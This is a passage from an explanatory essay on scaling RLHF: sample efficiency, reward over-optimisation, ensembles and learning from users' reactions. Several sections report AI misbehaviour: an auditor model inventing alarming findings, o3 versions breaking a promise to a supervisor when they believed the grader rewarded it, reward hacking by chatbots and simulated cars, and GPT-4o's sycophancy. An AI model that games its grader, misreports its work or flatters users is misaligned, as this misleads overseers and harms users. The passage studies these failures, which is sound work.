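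A slightly better method can therefore appear to save a lot of data, because the baseline gains so little from each extra label. The square-root-of-log formula has the same property. With p equal to 1, a method with 10 per cent larger gains at 200,000 comparisons would match the baseline with 15 times as much data. The saving is real for anyone who would otherwise have bought the labels, but it doesn't mean the resulting policy is ten times better.

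The thousandfold figure is much less certain. It is an untested prediction that extends the baseline's curve from 200,000 choices to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the measurements. For the multiple to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, the new system's exponent b must be about 2.2 times the baseline's. If the baseline's true exponent were 10 per cent larger than the fitted one, the predicted multiple would fall from 1,000 to about 460.

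A reward model made all the choices in the experiment in place of people, and its choices also determined how often each policy won. Google had built it from its Gemini 1.5 Pro language model and trained it on real human feedback. Its choices don't vary with fatigue or shifting standards, as people's can, and a policy that learned its peculiarities would have scored well in the final test. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model much larger than the models it judged, hoping its choices would be as hard to learn as those of real people, but whether the savings carry over to human raters is an open question.

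### Does careful selection really help?

Studies disagree about how much the choice of pairs matters. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, collecting comparisons during training. In one version, they chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. In the other, they chose pairs at random. When strong AI judges supplied the labels, careful selection brought no consistent improvement in win rates, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

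Oh and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, arguing that modern models need only slight adjustment and that a random sample of their outputs already contains plenty of useful contrasts. Selecting pairs did help one fragile model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. When it was trained to avoid harmful answers, some runs with random pairs severely damaged its general abilities, but runs with selected pairs did not.

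The conflict with the DeepMind result may be smaller than it looks. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which selected for large predicted differences rather than disagreement among reward models. Both methods they compared learn during training. The DeepMind baseline did not, so part of the baseline's tenfold disadvantage must come from judging only the original policy's outputs. In the DeepMind experiment, continuous learning with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the baseline. Selecting for disagreement among reward models does not always help either, since Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that choosing clips this way worsened performance on some tasks.

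Theory suggests why such a rule could fail. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that uncertainty about the size of a difference matters only if it leaves the winner in doubt. Suppose a reward model puts A between 1 and 5 points ahead of B, and puts C between 0.5 points behind D and 0.5 ahead. The first range is four times as wide, but A wins anywhere within it. A judgement on C and D is more useful because it can settle which is better. In tests on real preference datasets, selecting pairs this way gave more accurate reward models than existing methods did with the same number of labels.

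Yet *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs with large predicted differences in quality, and reports results as good as or better than those from ordinary datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels. The two recommendations serve different purposes, since close pairs reveal where a reward model might be wrong, while pairs with a clear winner give the policy an unambiguous example. People are also more likely to disagree about close pairs, so a rule that favours them and works with a simulated rater may send human raters the questions they answer least reliably.

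### More prompts without more judgements

A developer can also enlarge the set of prompts on which the policy trains. This requires no more human feedback, because the reward model scores the new responses. *Does RLHF Scale?* tested this with more than 200,000 training prompts and a model with 9 billion parameters. The reward rose steadily throughout training, but scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then barely improved.

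Sampling more responses to each prompt gave similar results. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 50.7 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training with four responses per prompt raised the average to 52.3, and training with sixteen raised it to 53.0. With a larger reward model, going from four responses to sixteen raised the average only from 53.5 to 53.6.

Additional labels for the reward model were more useful. In an experiment with 11,000 mathematics questions, the reward model became better at picking correct solutions as the number of labelled solutions grew. For the same number of labels, labelling solutions to more questions worked better than labelling more solutions to each question. Since those labels recorded whether an answer was correct, the finding may not fully apply to matters of taste.

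If it does carry over, the Heidelberg experiment spread its judgements badly. Its 16 raters all rated the same 800 translations of 400 sentences. Each average rating had a reliability of 0.86, so the set was equivalent to about 690 perfectly rated translations. If each rater had rated a different set of 800, the experiment would have covered 12,800 translations with a reliability of 0.28 each, equivalent to about 3,600 perfectly rated ones by the same discount for noise. The real advantage would probably have been smaller, because a small neural network might have memorised some of the noise.

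Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tested a much larger increase in prompts in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added 5 million new prompts to an existing 1 million, and performance did not improve. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then gradually declined.

The reward model scored each response to the new prompts by comparing it with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant that it rated the response as better. Responses to about 90 per cent of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and had scored highly because of patterns in their wording.

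Shen and colleagues kept only the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest scores, where the policy had most to learn and fewer opportunities to exploit the reward model. They also trained on programming and mathematics first, because they could check those responses with a program or against a known answer. Together, the two changes raised the larger model's overall score in human evaluations from 64.4 to 67.6. Performance fell when they kept 20 or 50 per cent of the new prompts instead of 10, and they concluded that good training prompts are scarce.

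Both studies increased the amount of training with a reward model but kept the human judgements behind it the same. So they don't show that human feedback stops being useful at scale, but they do show that developers can't replace missing judgements with millions of additional prompts.

### Using human labels to guide AI labels

Developers increasingly have language models write most of the labels while people check and guide the work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one of the largest efforts of this kind in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, many with unreliable labels, and used a smaller set of human-verified labels to clean the data.

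Human annotators first verified a varied set of pairs. They had to check factual claims by searching the web and have code run before judging it. They could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves. The researchers then trained a reward model on AI-written labels and tested it on the human-verified pairs to find its mistakes.

Those mistakes determined what to label next. For each human-verified pair that the reward model got wrong, the system retrieved eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For each pair the model got right, the system retrieved fewer the more confident the model was, with four at 60 per cent confidence and one at 90 per cent. Several language models then read similar examples with human labels and labelled the new pairs by a kind of vote. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

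In the next stage, the reward model from the first stage, a second one trained only on human-verified pairs, and the language models filtered and relabelled the remaining data without human involvement, leaving 26 million pairs in all. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model tested, which had 70 billion parameters. In further tests, Liu and colleagues found that both the number of pairs and the quality of the labels contributed to this improvement.

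The 2018 experiment also supplemented human ratings with automatic scores from BLEU. A language model, by contrast, can follow written guidelines and learn from examples of human judgement, so it can use a small set of human labels to judge many new cases.

These 26 million labels are still not equivalent to 26 million human opinions. If the annotating models all favour longer answers, for example, a vote among them won't remove that error, and the benchmarks may not reveal it. Liu and colleagues found that when reward models improved from about 80 to over 90 on the most popular benchmark, their scores on others often did not rise. To find out whether the AI-written labels have added anything that people value, a developer needs new judgements of the trained policy's outputs from people whose labels weren't used in training.

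## Training hard against a learned reward

Once a reward model exists, scoring more outputs takes only computing time. The easiest way to scale up from a few hundred judgements is therefore to collect no more and train the policy against the same reward model for longer. This eventually stops helping, as it did at ByteDance, where test scores peaked and then declined. Such over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

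### Why an accurate reward model can mislead

Developers usually test a reward model on judgements held out from its training. Those judgements are about the original policy's outputs, so the test covers only what that policy tends to produce. Suppose a reward model badly overrates translations that repeat a phrase, and the original policy repeats itself in one translation out of 100. The mistake barely lowers the model's accuracy in the test. But repetition earns high scores, so training makes it more common. If it spreads to half the translations, the reward model misjudges half of the policy's output.

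Small datasets lead to more mistakes of this kind. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the reward model values each feature of a translation by the average rating of the translations that have it. If a feature occurs in 8 of 800 rated translations, its average has a sampling error of 0.2/√8, or 0.07. Among 500 equally rare and useless features, the most overrated one will look about 0.21 better than it is by chance alone. With 80,000 rated translations, the largest error would be about 0.02. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so the most overrated features are the most likely to spread.

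Random errors don't by themselves make the policy worse. Gao and colleagues show this for a reward model whose score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, with both normally distributed. Outputs that score s points above average have a true quality that is, on average,

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points above average. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, half of any rise in the score is real, and the true quality never falls while the score rises.

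Quality falls only if its relation to the reward model's score changes as training changes the policy. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, even in answers so long that extra words no longer help. They believed that failures of this kind caused most of the decline in quality in their experiments.

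### Two curves

Measuring the decline with human raters would be expensive, because people would have to judge the policy's outputs again at every stage. Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model instead. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. As they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one of the smaller models, they scored the policy's answers with the gold model. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and measured gains in standard deviations.

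The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain R followed these curves:

Best of n samples: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gain grows, and β sets how strongly the reward model's mistakes reduce it as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several and have no derivation for them. They chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

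The table works through the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| d | KL divergence | Samples, n | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Picking the best of 22,000 answers is no better than picking the best of 6, and the gain would disappear entirely only at 24 million answers, more than anyone is likely to sample.

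Reinforcement learning can go past its peak more easily, because each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls to zero at d = 7.4. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises it to 1.79, so a moderately better reward model allows much more training. The two methods' coefficients aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning produces far more divergence for the same improvement.

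One question in the best-of-n experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which got a good gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely, and the last result is a reminder that gold scores aren't human judgments.

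### What data and model size change

Larger reward models trained on the same 90,000 comparisons gave higher peaks. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, so the improvement came from a smaller β. A developer with few judgements can therefore get more from them by starting from a larger pretrained model, although size made little difference in these experiments below about 2,000 comparisons.

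More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. But the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with reward model size, so the experiments provide no reliable formula for how far a policy can safely move when the reward model is trained on 800 or 8,000 judgements. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

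These results probably understate how serious the problem is with human feedback. The gold model labelled every pair consistently, and its labels were correct by definition. Human raters make random errors, and they sometimes choose an answer that only looks better.

Recent models still exploit weak rewards. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other language models for hidden bad behaviour. When the reward depended on how concerning the findings looked, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. Rewarding it for identifying a planted behaviour also failed, because it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but the researchers still had to include models with no hidden bad behaviour to keep false alarms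 rare.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the model diverges from its starting point, either with a KL penalty or by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but didn't change the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

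Choosing a budget requires human judgements, though imposing it does not. The right budget depends on the quality of the reward model, as in the law that links it to the amount of data, and the reward model's score does not show when the peak has passed, so people have to judge the trained policy. With 400 comparisons against the original policy, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, just small enough to tell a 55 per cent win rate from an even split. Checking five stopping points this way would take 2,000 comparisons, which could easily be more than the reward model was trained on.

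Limiting optimisation against the reward model also gives up some of the possible improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-reward experiment with open models and reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

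### Using several reward models

Coste and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 was enough if they replaced the single reward model with an ensemble of five. As in the DeepMind system, they trained the models on the same comparisons but started each from different random values, so the models' scores tend to differ where the data is unclear.

The benefit depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 2, while four give answer B a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 7. Averaging puts B ahead, at 2.2, because of one model's mistake. Taking the lowest score instead gives A 2 and B 1. A third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, A stays at 2 and B falls to −0.68.

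When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles achieved a final gold reward about 30 per cent higher than the average single model with clean labels, and up to about 75 per cent higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, simple averaging still led to over-optimisation, but the other two methods, which are more cautious, did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

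Ensembles require more computing but no additional human judgements, which makes them attractive when feedback is scarce. But they work by detecting disagreement among their members, so they can't correct a mistake that all the members have learned from the raters. The experiment couldn't reveal this weakness because its only labelling errors were random.

### Judging the policy's current outputs

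Collecting new human judgements addresses the problem more directly. If the policy has started to repeat phrases, people who rate its new translations will give them lower scores, and the next reward model can learn from those scores.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding up the k stages gives the original gain plus

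βd log k

With β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, two stages would add 0.94 to the gain of 1.36, and four would add 1.88. The calculation assumes the reward model is equally good at every stage, which could require as many judgements for each stage as for the first. It also assumes that the distances add together, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of how many comparisons are needed to bring a learned policy within a distance ε of the best one. When direct preference optimisation uses new comparisons of the current policy's outputs after each update, the number grows in proportion to log(1/ε). For any method that uses only comparisons of the starting policy's outputs, it grows in proportion to 1/ε² in the worst case. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles the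 number of comparisons in the first case, but multiplies it by up to 100 in the second.

The difference arises because a weak policy rarely produces the outputs that matter most. After one batch of judgements, the policy produces more of those outputs, so the next batch is more informative. But Kim and colleagues' result holds only if each batch exceeds a minimum size, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the best one. The proof also assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy has a simple mathematical form.

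The savings in the DeepMind experiment fit this theory, but its simulated rater could answer immediately. With human raters, training has to wait for each batch of ratings, and the developer has to keep them available until training ends.

### Repairing a reward where it fails

A developer can start from a rough reward and correct its mistakes instead of learning a new one from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested this on four simulated control problems. In one, self-driving cars had to keep motorway traffic flowing, and the designer's rough reward was average speed. The cars learned to block the slip road so that nobody else could join.

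Their method trains a policy on the rough reward and then compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A neural network learns a correction to add to the reward. When the rough reward ranks a pair of behaviours correctly, the method keeps the correction close to zero. When the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one, because rough rewards usually fail by overrating some behaviour.

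After two rounds of corrections, this method did better than every alternative in three of the four problems and matched the best alternative in the fourth, the traffic problem. It needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. With longer training, the repaired reward continued to work well in two of the problems, but performance eventually deteriorated in a third, which involved giving insulin to a diabetic patient.

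Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated judgements and no language tasks, so the savings may not carry over to translation. The repair approach would still suit translation, though. Researchers would train against BLEU scores first, show people where the resulting translations had got worse, and use the 800 ratings on those failures. The 2018 experiment instead mixed BLEU scores and human ratings from the start.

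### Models that learn to please the grader

Gao and colleagues expected their curves to fail for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model. Their own policies were not that capable. By 2026, researchers had begun to study a related tendency in advanced models called reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader is likely to reward and acts accordingly. The grader may be a reward model, a program that checks answers, or any other process that scores outputs.

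This differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a simulated boat that spins around to collect reward, which is reward hacking even though the boat has no concept of a reward. Conversely, a programming model might behave as intended for the wrong reason, deciding not to fake a test result only because a grader would probably notice.

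A reward-seeking model is hard to identify from its behaviour, because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what the grader rewards from what users want by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, including articles and style guides, in which the grader rewards one programming style and users prefer another. The second copy learned the reverse. If each copy tends to adopt the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works less well, because a capable model may suspect a test.

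To test the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions favored the grader more strongly on average, while the relative priority they gave to users, developers and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but finishing the task then required that tool.

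| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so it would have looked like the better model on an ordinary honesty test with a grader that rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account for OpenAI's alignment blog, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

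It isn't clear how general this effect is, because the strength of the trend varied between evaluations and the tests mostly involved programming. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one model, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable increase in reward-seeking.

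The simplest explanation for an increase in reasoning about the grader is that reinforcement learning strengthens any habit that goes along with high reward. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 per cent of its attempts, and these score 0.7 on average while the rest score 0.6. The overall average is 0.61, so the attempts with grader reasoning get an average push of +0.09 and the others −0.01, and the habit spreads even though nobody intended to reward it.

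Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, develops a mathematical framework for such changes. The framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model of reinforcement learning, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This is because working out what the grader rewards can help with every kind of programming problem, while a trick for one kind helps only with that kind. In the toy model, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate after sufficiently varied training.

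### Training longer on the same few judgements

Larger reward models and ensembles can extract more from a small dataset, so the 2018 forecast doesn't depend entirely on collecting more ratings. But researchers running the simulations could use the gold reward to find the peak, and Kreutzer and colleagues could use their TED development sentences to decide when to stop training. A team with only 800 ratings would have to hold some of them out, or collect new ones, to make that decision.

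A team would have to decide how many judgements to save for later rounds. The estimate from Gao and colleagues' curve favours many rounds, but a reward model may learn almost nothing from very small batches. Suppose the team can collect 3,000 comparisons for a broad task. If a reward model needs about 2,000 to do better than chance, ten batches of 300 would waste most of the early training. Collecting 2,000 first, then 1,000 on the trained policy's outputs, would avoid this and still give people a chance to catch new mistakes.

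Reward-seeking makes the final checks harder. If a model behaves well only when it expects a grader to reward it, it will keep scoring well however many more judgements the same kind of grader makes. The o3 results come from automatically graded training, so they don't show that human ratings have the same effect. But a reward model trained on human ratings is also a grader, and a capable policy could learn to seek high scores from it. The 2018 translation system was far too simple to represent who was rating it, so its success is not evidence about this risk in the much more capable models developers now train.

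## Feedback from the users of a live product

The Heidelberg students rated every translation on their list, but users of a commercial service choose whether to rate an output, and they usually don't. In Meta's AI chatbot, about one message in a thousand gets a heart. At that rate, a service that sends 100 million messages a day would collect 100,000 hearts a day at almost no cost. One might hope that the 2018 forecast would come true at this larger scale.

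However, users choose which outputs to react to, and their choices aren't random. Suppose they tap the heart after 2 in 1,000 friendly farewells but after 1 in 2,000 correct answers to tax questions. A reward model that counts silence as a zero will score the farewells four times as high on average. Collecting more hearts would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

Users also react to more than the quality of the output. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come after longer pauses between suggestions, and to go to programmers who had accepted a larger share in the past. The interface matters too. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, suggests code as people type. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), users dismissed 22 per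 cent fewer suggestions once the editor stopped repeating ones they had ignored, even though the language model was the same.

A user's next message may be more informative feedback than a button click. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback, such as requests for clarification, in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Training on the content of these replies, and not only on whether they were positive or negative, improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer and more complex ones.

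### Learning from a log of single outputs

A product's log records what the user asked, which output the system showed and how the user reacted. A developer who wants to know how well a different policy would have done can't work it out directly from the log, because the log mostly contains outputs that the old policy was likely to produce.

The standard correction is inverse propensity scoring, where "propensity" means the probability that the old policy would show a given output. Let μ be the old policy, π the new one, and δₜ the user's reward for the output yₜ shown for input xₜ. The estimated average reward of the new policy over T logged cases is

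V = (1/T) · Σ δₜ · π(yₜ | xₜ) / μ(yₜ | xₜ)

Suppose a sentence has two translations, A and B. The old policy shows A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and users give A an average reward of 0.5 and B an average of 0.9. A new policy that shows A 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent would earn an average of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.82. A log of 100 cases from the old policy contains about 80 As and 20 Bs. The formula gives each A a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each B a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The estimated average reward for the new policy is then (80 × 0.5 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.9 × 4)/100, which is also 0.82.

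This works because the old policy sometimes showed B. Most products show only the most probable output, since they don't want to give users anything worse. If the old policy always shows A, the log has 100 As with a weight of 0.2 each, and the formula gives 0.10 instead of 0.82. We can't detect the error from the log, because it has no data on B's reward, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Showing B very rarely is not much better. If B appears once in 1,000 cases, its weight is 800, so one careless tap can change the estimate a lot.

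In their 2020 review, Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledged proofs that learning from such logs is impossible in general, but they described several ways to make it work in practice. One is to rely on the variety of the inputs. The German word *Bank* can mean a bank or a bench, and a system that always shows its first choice will still write "bank" in some sentences and "bench" in others. Users' ratings can then show which contexts suit each word. The corresponding objective sets μ to 1 and maximises

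(1/T) · Σ δₜ · π(yₜ | xₜ)

As with direct training on the 2018 ratings, the policy could raise this total by making even poor translations more probable. Developers can stop training before this does much harm, subtract the average reward, or divide by the policy's average probability for the logged outputs. The division introduces a bias that shrinks as the log grows. Lawrence and Riezler used this division in 2018 to learn from real human feedback in a system that turns questions into formal queries.

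The most ambitious remedy adds a reward model, δ̂, which predicts the reward of outputs that the product never showed. The "doubly robust" objective is

(1/T) · Σ [ (δₜ − δ̂(xₜ, yₜ)) · π(yₜ | xₜ) + Σ δ̂(xₜ, y′) · π(y′ | xₜ) ]

The inner sum runs over outputs y′ that the new policy might produce. Suppose the log contains only A, and the reward model predicts 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. The inner sum is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.76. The first term corrects the error in the prediction for A by adding (0.5 − 0.6) × 0.2, or −0.02. The total is 0.74, which is much closer to the true value of 0.82 than the earlier 0.10. In simulations that Kreutzer and colleagues cite, this objective removed much of the disadvantage of learning from logs, even with an imperfect reward model.

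Still, the objective's only information about B comes from the reward model, and no user reaction to B can correct that model's errors, so even a long log of single outputs doesn't remove the risk of over-optimisation. The alternative is to show users the new policy's outputs and learn from their reactions straight away. Kreutzer and colleagues considered this too risky in 2020, partly because some users give hostile or misleading feedback. Within a few years, some companies were learning from users in this way several times a day.

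### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has published the most detailed account of training a general chatbot on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can give a response by holding a finger on it. They chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts were more strongly associated with users returning. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the responses they received on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5 per cent. These are only correlations, and people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

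The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, of which 100,000 had received a heart. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million messages. They then checked the model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried that version.

This is an impressive result, but the developers had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. In the next experiment, Han and colleagues trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards. Two came from trained annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety, with weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. The third was the heart reward, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Users then tried the three versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

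| Weight of the heart reward | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the smaller weight and 28 per cent with the larger. The 28 per cent rise is far too large to be chance. The 9.7 per cent rise is less secure (p = 0.03), because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many.

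The increase in "bye" came from the training data. People often gave a heart to close a conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy learned to say goodbye. With the larger weight, it sometimes answered a string of gibberish with a warm farewell, and repeated it each time the user typed more. Responses from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions as those from the baseline.

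The goodbyes were easy to spot, but they probably contributed little to the gain. Extra goodbyes appeared in about 2.1 per cent of responses. If a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, that adds about 2 hearts per 100,000 messages, out of a total gain of 28. Most of the rest presumably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found both by reading responses and with an automatic classifier. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The change of tone is harder to judge than the goodbyes, because it could be an improvement or another way of exploiting the reward.

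The live test can't settle this because it measured success in hearts, so it showed only that training for hearts produces more hearts. The only independent evidence in the table is the helpfulness score, which fell. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a predicted heart only when the helpfulness model rates the response highly, which should permit a "bye" at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

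### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

A second Meta project ran longer and led to a more cautious conclusion about such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven preceded the public launch in July 2024. Each of the other eight went through a week-long test in which randomly chosen users got the new version and others kept the old one.

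The team wanted to increase engagement, which it measured in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods during the week in which a user engaged with the product. Depth is the average total engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions improved both measures. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

Not all of this came from learning from feedback, because the product also gained new features. Letting users ask characters for pictures raised breadth by 1.7 per cent on its own. A more controlled comparison supports the idea that fresh data matters. Starting from the same model, the team trained one version on prompts from conversations with the latest model and another on prompts from conversations with older ones. The first version had 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth.

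Version 12 was the one failure among eight launches. Depth fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth hardly changed, although the reward model had scored the new version's responses higher than the old one's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on prompts from users' conversations. Successful versions had usually had win rates between 50 and 65 per cent. On prompts from internal testing, version 12's win rate was only 43.7 per cent. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised, and they now treat a win rate above 65 per cent, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning. The threshold is a rule of thumb based on a single failure, but checking it requires no new judgements.

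The team also trained models to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user replied within ten minutes. They found four biases in these signals:

- Users often ignored a clarifying question and then gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model that predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over useful questions.
- Reactions came at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common.
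- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation, which doesn't help it decide which of two responses to the same message is better.
- A reaction often reflected the user's mood from earlier in the conversation and not the latest response.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Nie and colleagues kept user signals out of direct reinforcement learning. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. The team used the reply and thumbs-up signals only to help rank candidate responses, from which it picked examples for supervised training. This puts much less optimization pressure on the signals, because the policy can't keep adapting to their errors.

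This outcome is some evidence against the simplest version of the 2018 forecast. Meta had millions of users and a strong commercial reason to learn from them directly, but it still relied on people it paid to judge responses carefully.

### Engagement and benefit

Even perfectly measured engagement isn't the same as benefit to the user. Suppose someone wants help wording an apology to a friend. A chatbot that needs five rounds of revision scores higher on depth than one that produces a good draft at once. Similarly, breadth rises when a lonely person talks to a character every evening, whether the person is getting real comfort or putting off calling a friend.

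Meta's two signals encourage opposite mistakes. Training for heart reactions taught a chatbot to end conversations too early, while a reward for replies within ten minutes would favour prolonging them. Neither signal measures whether users got what they wanted.

Users may also lose out in ways that engagement doesn't measure. Version 7 of the character model scored 50.5 per cent on a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0 for the Llama model it came from. That may be an acceptable loss in a product for entertainment, but the developers know about it only because they also ran ordinary benchmarks. Week-long tests are also unlikely to detect effects on users that take months to develop.

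### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

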